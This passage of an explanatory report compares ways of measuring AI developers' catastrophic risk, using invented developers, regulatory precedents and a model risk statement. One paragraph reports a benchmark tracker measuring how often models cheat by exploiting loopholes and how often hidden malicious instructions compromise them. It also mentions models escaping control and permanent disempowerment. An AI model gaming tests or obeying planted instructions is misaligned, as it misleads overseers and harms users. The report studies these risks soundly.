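The safeguard is worth buying if permanent disempowerment would be at least as bad as losing $20 trillion, or $2,500 per person. Officials who reject it would have to defend a lower figure, which is harder than overlooking a blank cell. The calculation still depends on the 1 in a million chance. If the true chance were 1 in a billion, the loss would have to be at least $2.5 million per person to justify the same safeguard.

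## Ranking developers under each unit

The table below gives a yearly figure in every unit for each of the four invented developers. C's monetized harm covers only deaths because its economic loss is blank. The last column assumes that each person who dies loses 40 years of life and that disempowerment has a disability weight of 0.1 for 50 years.

| Developer | Expected deaths | Expected economic loss | Monetized harm at $14.2 million per death | Monetized harm at $2.5 million per death | DALYs |
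|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cyber loss, attack) | 20 | $6 billion | $6.3 billion | $6.05 billion | 800 |
| B (pandemic) | 300 | $0.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.05 billion | 12,000 |
| C (extinction) | 800 | None entered | $11.4 billion | $2.0 billion | 32,000 |
| D (disempowerment) | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 40,000 |

C is the most dangerous by expected deaths and by dollars at the American rate. At $2.5 million per death, close to the world-average value, A is three times as bad as C. D comes first in DALYs, but only because of the invented weight. B doesn't come first in any column, though it would lead on expected deaths if the regulator moved extinction to its own line.

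### The break-even rate

The break-even rate is the value per death at which two developers have the same monetized harm. Write L for a developer's expected economic loss, E for its expected deaths and v for the value per death. A and B are equal when

L_A + v × E_A = L_B + v × E_B

Solving for v gives the difference in economic loss divided by the difference in expected deaths:

v = (L_A − L_B) / (E_B − E_A)

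For the three developers with deaths to count, this gives:

A and B: ($6 billion − $0.3 billion) / (300 − 20) = $20.4 million

A and C: ($6 billion − $0) / (800 − 20) = $7.7 million

B and C: ($0.3 billion − $0) / (800 − 300) = $0.6 million

The developer with more expected deaths has the larger monetized harm above the break-even rate, and the developer with the larger economic loss has it below that rate.

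| Value per death | Most dangerous first |
|---|---|
| Below $0.6 million | A, B, C |
| $0.6 million to $7.7 million | A, C, B |
| $7.7 million to $20.4 million | C, A, B |
| Above $20.4 million | C, B, A |

A regulator can use this table without an exact value per death. The US Department of Transportation's low and high values, raised in step with its central one, are about $8 million and $19.8 million. Both fall in the third row, so American officials could disagree about the value by more than a factor of two and still rank the developers the same way. British officials, who use £2 million to £3 million, would put A first. The $150,000 that economists assigned to a death in a poor country in 1995 falls in the top row.

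The analyst can include D in the comparison if they accept its disability weight. D's 40,000 DALYs equal 1,000 deaths at 40 years of life lost per death, so D ranks above C at any value per death and above A when that value exceeds $6.1 million.

Counting future people changes the result much more. If the extinction toll also includes the 10^17 future lives that Kent thought possible, C has 10 billion expected deaths a year and its break-even rate with A is 60 cents.

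Uncertainty about deaths also matters more than the choice between official values. Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths ran from about a twelfth of his central figure to about 22 times that figure. The same proportions would put B between 26 and 6,500 deaths a year. With everything else unchanged, B's break-even rate with A would be almost $1 billion per death at 26 deaths a year and about $0.9 million at 6,500. An analyst who publishes a break-even rate should also publish its range.

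### When the unit does not matter

Sometimes one developer is at least as bad as another on every line of the estimate and worse on at least one. The choice of unit can't then reverse their order. Suppose A's next model would raise its figures to 30 expected deaths and $7 billion of expected loss. The formula gives

($7 billion − $6 billion) / (20 − 30) = −$100 million

A's new model is worse than its old one at any dollar value per death a regulator might use, because it would look safer only to someone who put a negative value on a death. Economists call this dominance. *Ranking Metrics* (2026), a paper on ranking investments and insurance losses, requires a version of the same rule for any sensible ranking, namely that a position that does at least as well as another in every outcome must never rank lower.

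The test works only if the estimate has a line for each harm that matters. With lines for expected deaths, economic loss, extinction and permanent disempowerment, none of the four developers dominates another. Without the disempowerment line, A, B and C all dominate D, whose remaining figures are zero. An analyst who expects a dispute about whose deaths count can put domestic and foreign deaths on separate lines, so that any dominance holds for readers on both sides.

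People who are averse to catastrophes can also compare the chance that each developer causes at least 1,000 deaths, at least a million, and so on. Developer A is more likely than Developer B to cause at least 1,000 deaths (2% a year versus 0.003%), but only B could cause a million.

### What reverses the order in practice

The main cause of reversals is the mix of cyber and biological risk. The only published estimates of any size for the two are in different units. Anterola and colleagues put the added cyber damage from open access to a model like Mythos Preview at about $68 billion a year, and Righetti put the added deaths from AI that coaches would-be bioterrorists at 12,000 a year. Suppose one developer's models did only the first kind of harm and another's only the second:

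$68 billion / 12,000 = about $5.7 million per death

The first developer would look worse at the world-average value of a death, while the second would look worse at the American value. Neither estimate describes a real company's total risk. The cyber inputs are illustrative and the death figure is a median, but the result suggests that the value chosen for a death could decide how real developers rank.

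The ranking depends almost as much on where the victims live. If only American deaths count, A ranks ahead of B, provided all of A's victims are American. C's expected deaths fall from 800 a year to about 31, and its monetized harm falls from $11.4 billion to about $0.4 billion, compared with $6.3 billion for A.

A missing scenario can have a larger effect than either. If C's analysts never considered extinction, C would score zero in every column and look as safe as D. B would also look safer if its analysts left out only the most extreme version of the pandemic, which would cut its expected deaths from 300 to 54 and raise its break-even rate with A from $20.4 million to about $168 million.

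More users usually means more attempts at misuse, so the size of the user base affects any total. Suppose A has 600 million users and B has 50 million. At $14.2 million per death, A's harm is about $10 per user and B's is about $91, so B looks much worse per user although A does more harm overall. Energy researchers make a similar adjustment when they compare power sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, but they still disagree. *Comparing electricity generation technologies based on multiple criteria scores* (2021) averaged estimates for coal of 10, 25 and 60 deaths per terawatt-hour from three sources.

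AI has no agreed unit of output comparable to the terawatt-hour, and harm doesn't always grow with the number of users. A terrorist group needs only one account, and a model that escaped control during internal testing might have no outside users at all. A per-user figure is reasonable for fraud but misleading for C or D.

Two figures may also be impossible to compare because one covers a developer's total risk and the other covers only the risk its model adds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies that report added risk measure it against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models.

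### Looking safer without changing the model

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, lets developers present risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The estimate can be in words such as "moderate", or in numbers such as a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. With this much freedom, Developer A would benefit from reporting expected deaths, which leave out its $6 billion of cyber losses. B and C would prefer to report economic loss, and D scores zero in every standard unit.

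B could also keep dollars as its unit and change the inputs one at a time.

| Cumulative change | Expected deaths counted | Value per death | Value of B's deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | $14.2 million | $4.26 billion |
| Leave out the extreme pandemic | 54 | $14.2 million | $767 million |
| Count only Americans | About 2 | $14.2 million | $29 million |
| Use the Federal Emergency Management Agency's value | About 2 | $8.75 million | $18 million |

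The final figure is less than a two-hundredth of the first, but B's models are as dangerous as before. Each step has a reasonable defence. Analysts often set aside scenarios they find far-fetched, national agencies do count their own citizens, and Righetti used the same $8.75 million. An auditor who judged the steps separately might therefore approve them all.

Monetized harm also allows trades that few people would accept if they saw them. If A cut its expected cyber losses by $1 billion a year, its expected deaths could rise from 20 to 90 and its reported total would stay about the same, at $14.2 million per death. Some industries deliberately allow such offsets under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which accepts a new risk if the operator has reduced others by as much. Reporting deaths and losses separately makes the trade visible.

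Auditors need the inputs to catch any of this, and they need some independence from the company. Studies of early AI audits, which Ziosi and colleagues review, found that the developer often chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. With proper access, an auditor should look for several warning signs:

- The developer has changed its unit, value per death or population since its last report. Recalculating the old estimate by the new method shows how much of any improvement is real.
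- Its main danger scores zero in the chosen unit, as A's cyber losses do in expected deaths.
- Other companies or outside experts list a scenario that the developer has left out without explanation.
- The result falls just under a limit, or the value per death falls just on the favourable side of a break-even rate.
- The report gives harm per user and no total.

None of these proves bad faith. For example, a company may change its value per death because the government changed its own. But the auditor can publish the figure under both the old and the new choice so readers can see how much the change mattered.

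### Published ratings of real developers

Nobody appears to have published expected deaths or total monetized harm for several real developers on a common basis, so developers can't be ranked in either unit. Company frameworks don't provide a basis for ranking either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of them states the risk it will accept as both a probability and a severity. The closest available comparison puts GPT-5.5's test result into the cyber calculation for Mythos Preview, which gives harm of $55.9 billion a year for GPT-5.5 and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. That comparison covers only cybercrime and depends on one simulated attack. If GPT-5.5 also caused 845 more expected deaths a year than Mythos Preview, the two models' total harm would be equal when each death is valued at $14.2 million.

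Regulatory proposals tend to assume that risk estimates for individual companies will exist. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In its baseline scenario, which it takes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the cap cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The paper presents these numbers as inputs to a scenario, not as estimates for any laboratory.

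Existing ratings of developers measure things other than expected deaths or dollars. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+ and 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Mistral came last with 0.33. The grades are for safety practices, so a company whose models could do little damage might earn an F and still have lower expected harm than Anthropic.

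The dominance test still works on letter grades. Anthropic's grades are at least as good as Google DeepMind's in all six areas and better in five, so no choice of weights could put Google DeepMind ahead. Anthropic's grades also dominate OpenAI's, but only because of rounding. Both companies have a C+ on risk assessment, where the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads.

Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai fail the test. Meta ranks fourth overall and Z.ai fifth, but Z.ai has the better grade for current harms, a C- to Meta's D-. Each reviewer chose their own weights for combining the grades, and there is a break-even weight just as there is a break-even value per death. Z.ai passes Meta once current harms receive more than about 44% of the total weight, if we use the index's numerical values for the letters and divide the remaining weight equally among the other five areas.

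A newer rating measures how models behave. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the safety startup Gray Swan tested models on 17 benchmarks. One measured how often models cheated by exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Another measured how often attackers could compromise models by hiding malicious instructions in text the models processed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Google therefore looks best or among the worst depending on the test and the model. Converting either rate into deaths or dollars would require knowing the number of real-world attempts and the harm from each success.

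### Severity levels in the 2025 expert survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks, used one scale for deaths, money and much else. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. They rated 24 risks, such as disinformation and AI-assisted weapons, but did not rate individual developers.

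For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The research group MIT FutureTech has published the full scale, which defines each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
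| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The scale therefore mixes deaths with dollars, and the instructions told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. One million deaths and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophic, which implies $100,000 per death. The top of the severe level implies $10,000 per death, and the top of the substantial level about $1 million per casualty. As with the "or" in the state laws, nobody intended these ratios as prices, but two experts could choose the same level for very different events. At $14.2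 million per death, for example, a million deaths is 142 times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of more than 1 million. After a pilot test, they also raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap between the top two levels. Anterola and colleagues estimate that added cybercrime costs $68 billion a year, which falls in the gap if an expert counts one year but is catastrophic if the expert counts five.

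Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimates were for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%). Forecasting tournaments that asked about events killing more than 800 million people produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period. Much of that gap probably comes from the study's looser definition of catastrophe. The study also notes that its participants were risk specialists without a forecasting track record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

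The study also reports a mean severity for each risk on the 1-to-5 scale, which doesn't always rank the risks in the same order as the chance of catastrophe. Competition between developers has a slightly higher mean severity than concentration of power (3.49 against 3.47) but a lower chance of catastrophe (16.6% against 18.0%). These differences are well within the margin of error, but averaging ranked levels can also cause what *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls "risk inversion", in which the event with the higher real risk gets the lower score.

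The four invented developers show how large an inversion can be. A's $30 billion cyber loss falls in the gap between levels, so suppose it counts as severe, like A's attack. The chance of at least one of them in five years is about 70%. If the other 30% counts as negligible, the mean severity is

0.70 × 4 + 0.30 × 1 = 3.1

Developers B, C and D could cause catastrophic events, but the probabilities are so low that their mean severities all round to 1.0. C has 40 times as many expected deaths as A but a third of A's score.

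Ranking developers only by their chance of a catastrophic outcome avoids the averaging, but it treats B's 10 million deaths the same as C's 8 billion. B comes first, with 30 times D's probability and 300 times C's. A scores zero, even though its models are the most likely of the four to do serious damage in any given year.

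## Choosing the unit for the decision and writing the statement

Three of the four invented developers rank first under at least one unit, so a regulator should choose the unit before seeing which company it favours. Regulators of other rare disasters have faced the same problem, and they mostly use different units for different decisions, even about the same hazard.

### Limits on public danger

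Under Part 450 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's licensing regulations, a commercial rocket launch may expose the public to no more than 0.0001 expected casualties, a count that includes serious injuries as well as deaths. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. Neither limit involves money, so the value of the satellite on board doesn't affect whether a launch meets them.

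Ten thousand launches at the first limit would produce one expected casualty. Developer B's 300 expected deaths a year would equal the expected casualties allowed for 3 million launches.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in terms of health. Under its 1986 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face, with a similar goal for cancer. NRC staff translate the first goal into a chance of about 1 in 2 million a year of being killed by a reactor accident, for the average person nearby.

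A limit on individual risk would not work for AI. In a given year, each person has about a 1 in 27 million chance of dying in Developer B's pandemic and a 1 in 10 million chance of dying from Developer C's extinction risk. Both are well below the nuclear goal of 1 in 2 million. But a reactor accident threatens the people who live nearby, while B and C endanger everyone, and a 1 in 2 million risk to each of 8 billion people allows 4,000 expected deaths a year. A limit for AI should therefore apply to total expected deaths worldwide, with separate caps on the probabilities of extinction and permanent disempowerment.

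### Cost-benefit tests

The NRC uses money for a different decision. Its rule on changes to existing plants doesn't let cost excuse an operator from a change that adequate protection requires. For most improvements beyond that level, the NRC weighs the cost against the benefit, and since 2022 it has valued radiation exposure at $5,200 per person-rem. A person-rem is one rem of radiation dose received by one person. The figure comes from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $9 million and a chance of fatal cancer of about 0.00058 per rem:

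$9 million × 0.00058 = about $5,200

An upgrade that spared 1,000 people 2 rem each would be worth $10.4 million. AI regulators could follow the same order, first applying a limit measured in deaths that holds regardless of the benefits, then using dollars to decide which further safeguards are worth their cost.

Climate economists use the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) added deaths from extreme temperatures to DICE, a model of the climate and the economy, which raised the social cost from $37 to $258 a ton. The paper also reported 0.000226 deaths per ton, or one for every 4,434 tons.

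Suppose a rule costs $100 million and prevents a million tons of emissions. It fails the cost-benefit test if the damage from each ton is valued at $37, but passes at $258. An official who distrusts the dollar value can still see that the rule prevents about 226 deaths.

Bressler's central figures come from one model and one path of future emissions. His range for deaths per ton runs from below zero, meaning that milder winters save more people than heat kills, to three times the central figure. An AI estimate based on one team's model deserves at least as much caution, because AI forecasters have far less data than climate researchers.

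### Insurance and liability

The FAA also uses dollars when it decides how much insurance a launch operator must buy. Under Part 440 of its regulations, the agency calculates a maximum probable loss, the largest claim a launch could reasonably be expected to cause. For claims by the public, it ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in 10 million. The operator must buy coverage up to the maximum probable loss or $500 million, whichever is lower, and may buy less if the market doesn't offer that much at a reasonable price.

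This calculation also needs a dollar value for each casualty. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that the FAA was still using $3 million per casualty, a figure from 1988.

A maximum probable loss can rank developers differently from an expected loss. Developer A's cyber loss and Developer B's pandemic are both far more likely than 1 in 10 million, so A would need at least $30 billion of cover and B at least $10 trillion, not counting payments for deaths. B's expected economic loss is a twentieth of A's, but B would need more than 300 times as much cover. If cover were capped at $500 million, insurance would pay for 1/60 of A's loss and 1/20,000 of B's.

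Insurers also need to know how often losses happen. Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss over a period t, N(t) is the number of events in that period, and each Z is the loss from one event. If A's cyber losses happen 0.2 times a year on average, the chance of two or more within five years is about 26%. An insurer that kept only enough money for one $30 billion loss would have roughly a one in four chance of running out in that time. Carpenter and colleagues would also keep the people who write the scenarios separate from the underwriters who price them, and want the results mainly to inform decision-makers, whether or not anyone sells a policy.

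No insurer could pay for B's pandemic, and B would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable disaster that the same conduct risked. Suppose B has a 2% yearly chance of such an accident. Dividing its monetized harm by that chance gives the award that would make B bear the whole expected cost:

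$4.56 billion / 0.02 = $228 billion

That is the simplest version of the calculation. Weil would also account for how much precautions against the smaller accident reduce the larger risk. At the world-average value of $2.4 million per death, the award drops to $51 billion. Either award could bankrupt B, and the method works only if a smaller accident happens first.

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) would make the government the insurer and charge developers a fee based on their risk, which would help pay for safety research. The government would survey experts, including the developers, and reward honest answers. If the fee equalled monetized harm, B would pay $4.56 billion a year and C $11.4 billion. Charging in advance also works for C, which liability could not deter. But D would pay nothing unless the government put a price on permanent disempowerment, and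 C's fee depends on a probability that nobody can check. For C and D, a cap on the probability seems a better main safeguard than a fee.

### Comparisons over time

Because official values change, a developer's record over several years should be in both deaths and dollars of a fixed year. In 2022 the NRC raised its value for radiation exposure from $2,000 to $5,200 per person-rem. For a plant that exposed the public to 100 person-rem a year, the reported annual harm would have risen from $200,000 to $520,000 even though the plant released no more radiation.

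A new method can even hide an increase. Suppose B reports 300 expected deaths this year and 240 next year, after its analysts adopt a new epidemic model. If the new model would have given 220 for this year, B's expected deaths have risen by 20, although the reported figures fell by 60.

### What happened when the EPA stopped converting

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided in 2026 to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, and it first applied that decision in a rule on gas turbines. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) gives January 15 as the effective date, but a correction the EPA issued in July gives March 16.

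In the economic analysis for the rule, the EPA (2026) gave specific reasons for its complaint about "false precision". It criticised its own practice of multiplying tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton, which ignores where the pollution is released and how many people breathe it. It also questioned whether it should count benefits in places where the air already meets national standards. The agency said it would study the question, seek peer review of any new methods and go back to pricing once it was "confident enough in the modeling".

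According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told the New York Times that the change could answer a separate, long-standing criticism from business groups that the government gives too much weight to fine particles when it regulates other pollutants.

A reader can't tell from the turbine analysis whether the rule will increase or reduce deaths. The rule tightens limits on some turbines and loosens them on some large, efficient ones. The EPA estimates that it will save operators between $34 million and $87 million, using a 3% discount rate. For pollution, the EPA gives yearly changes in tons of nitrogen oxides, and the total through 2032 ranges from a cut of 765 tons to an increase of 220 tons. The savings include 30 years of fuel for each efficient turbine, while the pollution figures stop in 2032. The chapter on benefits describes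 asthma, hospital admissions and premature death but doesn't estimate how many people would be affected.

The choice of rule mattered more than those small totals suggest. According to E&E News' *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards*, the EPA had projected that the Biden administration's draft would cut nitrogen oxides by almost 2,700 tons in 2032, compared with at most about 300 tons under the final version. The difference is roughly 2,400 tons or more that year, and no dollar figure includes its effect on health.

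Critics answered that the EPA already reported its uncertainty. Resources for the Future points out that the agency's software produces ranges for the number of deaths and their dollar value. For deaths from fine particles, the agency gave separate estimates from two studies and told readers not to average them. The evidence doesn't show a safe level of fine particles, so air that meets the standard can still kill. Costs are uncertain too, but the turbine analysis covers that in only six lines. Hirji reported in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that Joseph Goffman, who ran the air office under Biden, said the agency could simply give a range.

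These replies are convincing about the analyses but less so about how the agency presented them. In its 2024 press release on fine particles, the agency promised "up to" $46 billion in net benefits and "as much as" $77 for every dollar spent, but gave no lower figures in that passage.

The EPA soon applied the policy more widely. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) cites an internal email that applied the new wording to all proposals from the air office. According to Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), by August the agency had taken the same approach to rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products, and had extended it to sulfur dioxide and greenhouse gases. That opinion article also accuses the EPA of no longer estimating lives saved, and of discounting industry's costs at the same rates it calls too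 uncertain to use for benefits. The turbine analysis supports both accusations.

The policy's legal position is unsettled. Six health and environmental groups challenged the turbine rule in a federal appeals court in March, and the oil and gas industry also challenged it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). The groups object that the EPA counted the cost of pollution controls but not the savings from cleaner air, according to NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*. According to Bracewell, Holmstead told NPR that agencies must consider both costs and benefits, but that no enforceable rule specifies how.

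Others have continued to convert deaths into dollars. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the forgone health benefits of repealing the federal standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. The lesson for AI may be that the EPA's objections to its dollar values did not require it to remove the death count too. A statement that lists deaths separately is still informative even if officials reject every price per death.

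### Four formats

| Format | Developer A | Developer B | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 20 | 300 | A's $6 billion of cyber losses |
| Dollars only | $6.28 billion | $4.56 billion | How many people die, and at what value per death |
| Both, unconverted | 20 deaths, $6 billion | 300 deaths, $0.3 billion | Which developer is worse overall |
| Both, with a converted total | 20 deaths, $6 billion, total $6.28 billion | 300 deaths, $0.3 billion, total $4.56 billion | Extinction and disempowerment, unless they have their own lines |

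A public danger limit can be stated in deaths alone if another rule covers financial harm. An insurer working out what it might have to pay can use dollars alone, though the public would learn little from that figure.

Leaving deaths and dollars unconverted most accurately reflects what the analyst knows, and it works well for comparisons over time. But a regulator with one budget still has to weigh deaths against dollars. If the statement doesn't include a conversion, each official will make one privately, perhaps at a value nobody else would accept.

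The fourth format is the best for a general statement because it shows how deaths are traded against dollars and lets readers redo the calculation. Its main weakness is that journalists and ministers may quote only the total. Putting the total last and showing it at several values per death makes it harder to quote alone.

### A model statement for Developer B

B's original inputs include no extinction or disempowerment scenario, so this example adds invented upper limits for both. Leaving them out would look like a claim that the risk is zero.

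| Line | Developer B's statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Harm added by B's models in one year, worldwide, compared with a world without them |
| Expected deaths | 300 (90% range: 26 to 6,500) |
| Main scenario | Pandemic, 3 in 100,000 chance a year, 10 million deaths on average |
| Worst case included | 820 million deaths, 3 in 10 million chance a year; accounts for 82% of expected deaths |
| Expected economic loss, without deaths | $0.3 billion (90% range: $26 million to $6.5 billion); leaves out the victims' own lost earnings |
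| Probability of extinction | Below 1 in 1 billion a year; not in the totals |
| Probability of permanent disempowerment, with survivors | Below 1 in 1 billion a year; includes permanent rule by a few people; not in the totals |
| Value of a statistical life (VSL) used | $14.2 million, US Department of Transportation, 2025 dollars |
| Total at that value | $4.56 billion |
| Total at $2.4 million per death | $1.02 billion |
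| Total at $19.8 million per death | $6.24 billion |
| Not counted | Illness among survivors |
| Changes since the last statement | None in method, population or value per death |

The two other values are the rough world average and the top of the Department of Transportation's range. Readers who prefer another value v can work out their own total:

total = $0.3 billion + 300 × v

The estimates of deaths and economic loss rise and fall together because the uncertainty in both comes mostly from doubt about how likely the pandemic is. At $14.2 million per death, the total ranges from about $0.4 billion to $99 billion. Changing the value per death moves the total only from $1.02 billion to $6.24 billion. A statement that gave three totals without ranges would lead readers to think that the value per death was the main uncertainty.

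Leaving the extinction line out of the 300 makes little difference, because it could add at most 8 expected deaths a year (8 billion people times an annual chance of 1 in 1 billion). If B could only show that the chance was below 1 in 10 million, the omitted line could add up to 800 expected deaths a year, more than the 300 from all the other lines combined.

### Checklist for judging a statement

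1. **What decision is it for?** A figure that helps an insurer set a premium doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release.
2. **Can you rebuild the total?** Multiply the expected deaths by the value per death and add the economic loss. If the result differs from the published total, ask what else the analyst included.
3. **Does every zero mean zero?** "Not assessed", "too small to matter" and "no price agreed" are different answers, and a blank cell could mean any of them.
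4. **Whose deaths count?** Look for the population, the period and the comparison with a world without the model.
5. **How bad is the worst case, and how likely?** Check how much of the expected total comes from it.
6. **Do the costs have ranges too?** Be suspicious if the harm looks uncertain and the cost of preventing it looks exact.
7. **Would another value per death change your decision?** Try the lowest and highest values you would accept. If the decision changes, check where the break-even rate falls.
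8. **Who chose the scenarios and the probabilities?** If the developer did both, ask whether an outsider could add a scenario.
9. **Is it comparable with last year's?** If the method changed, look for last year's figure under the new method.
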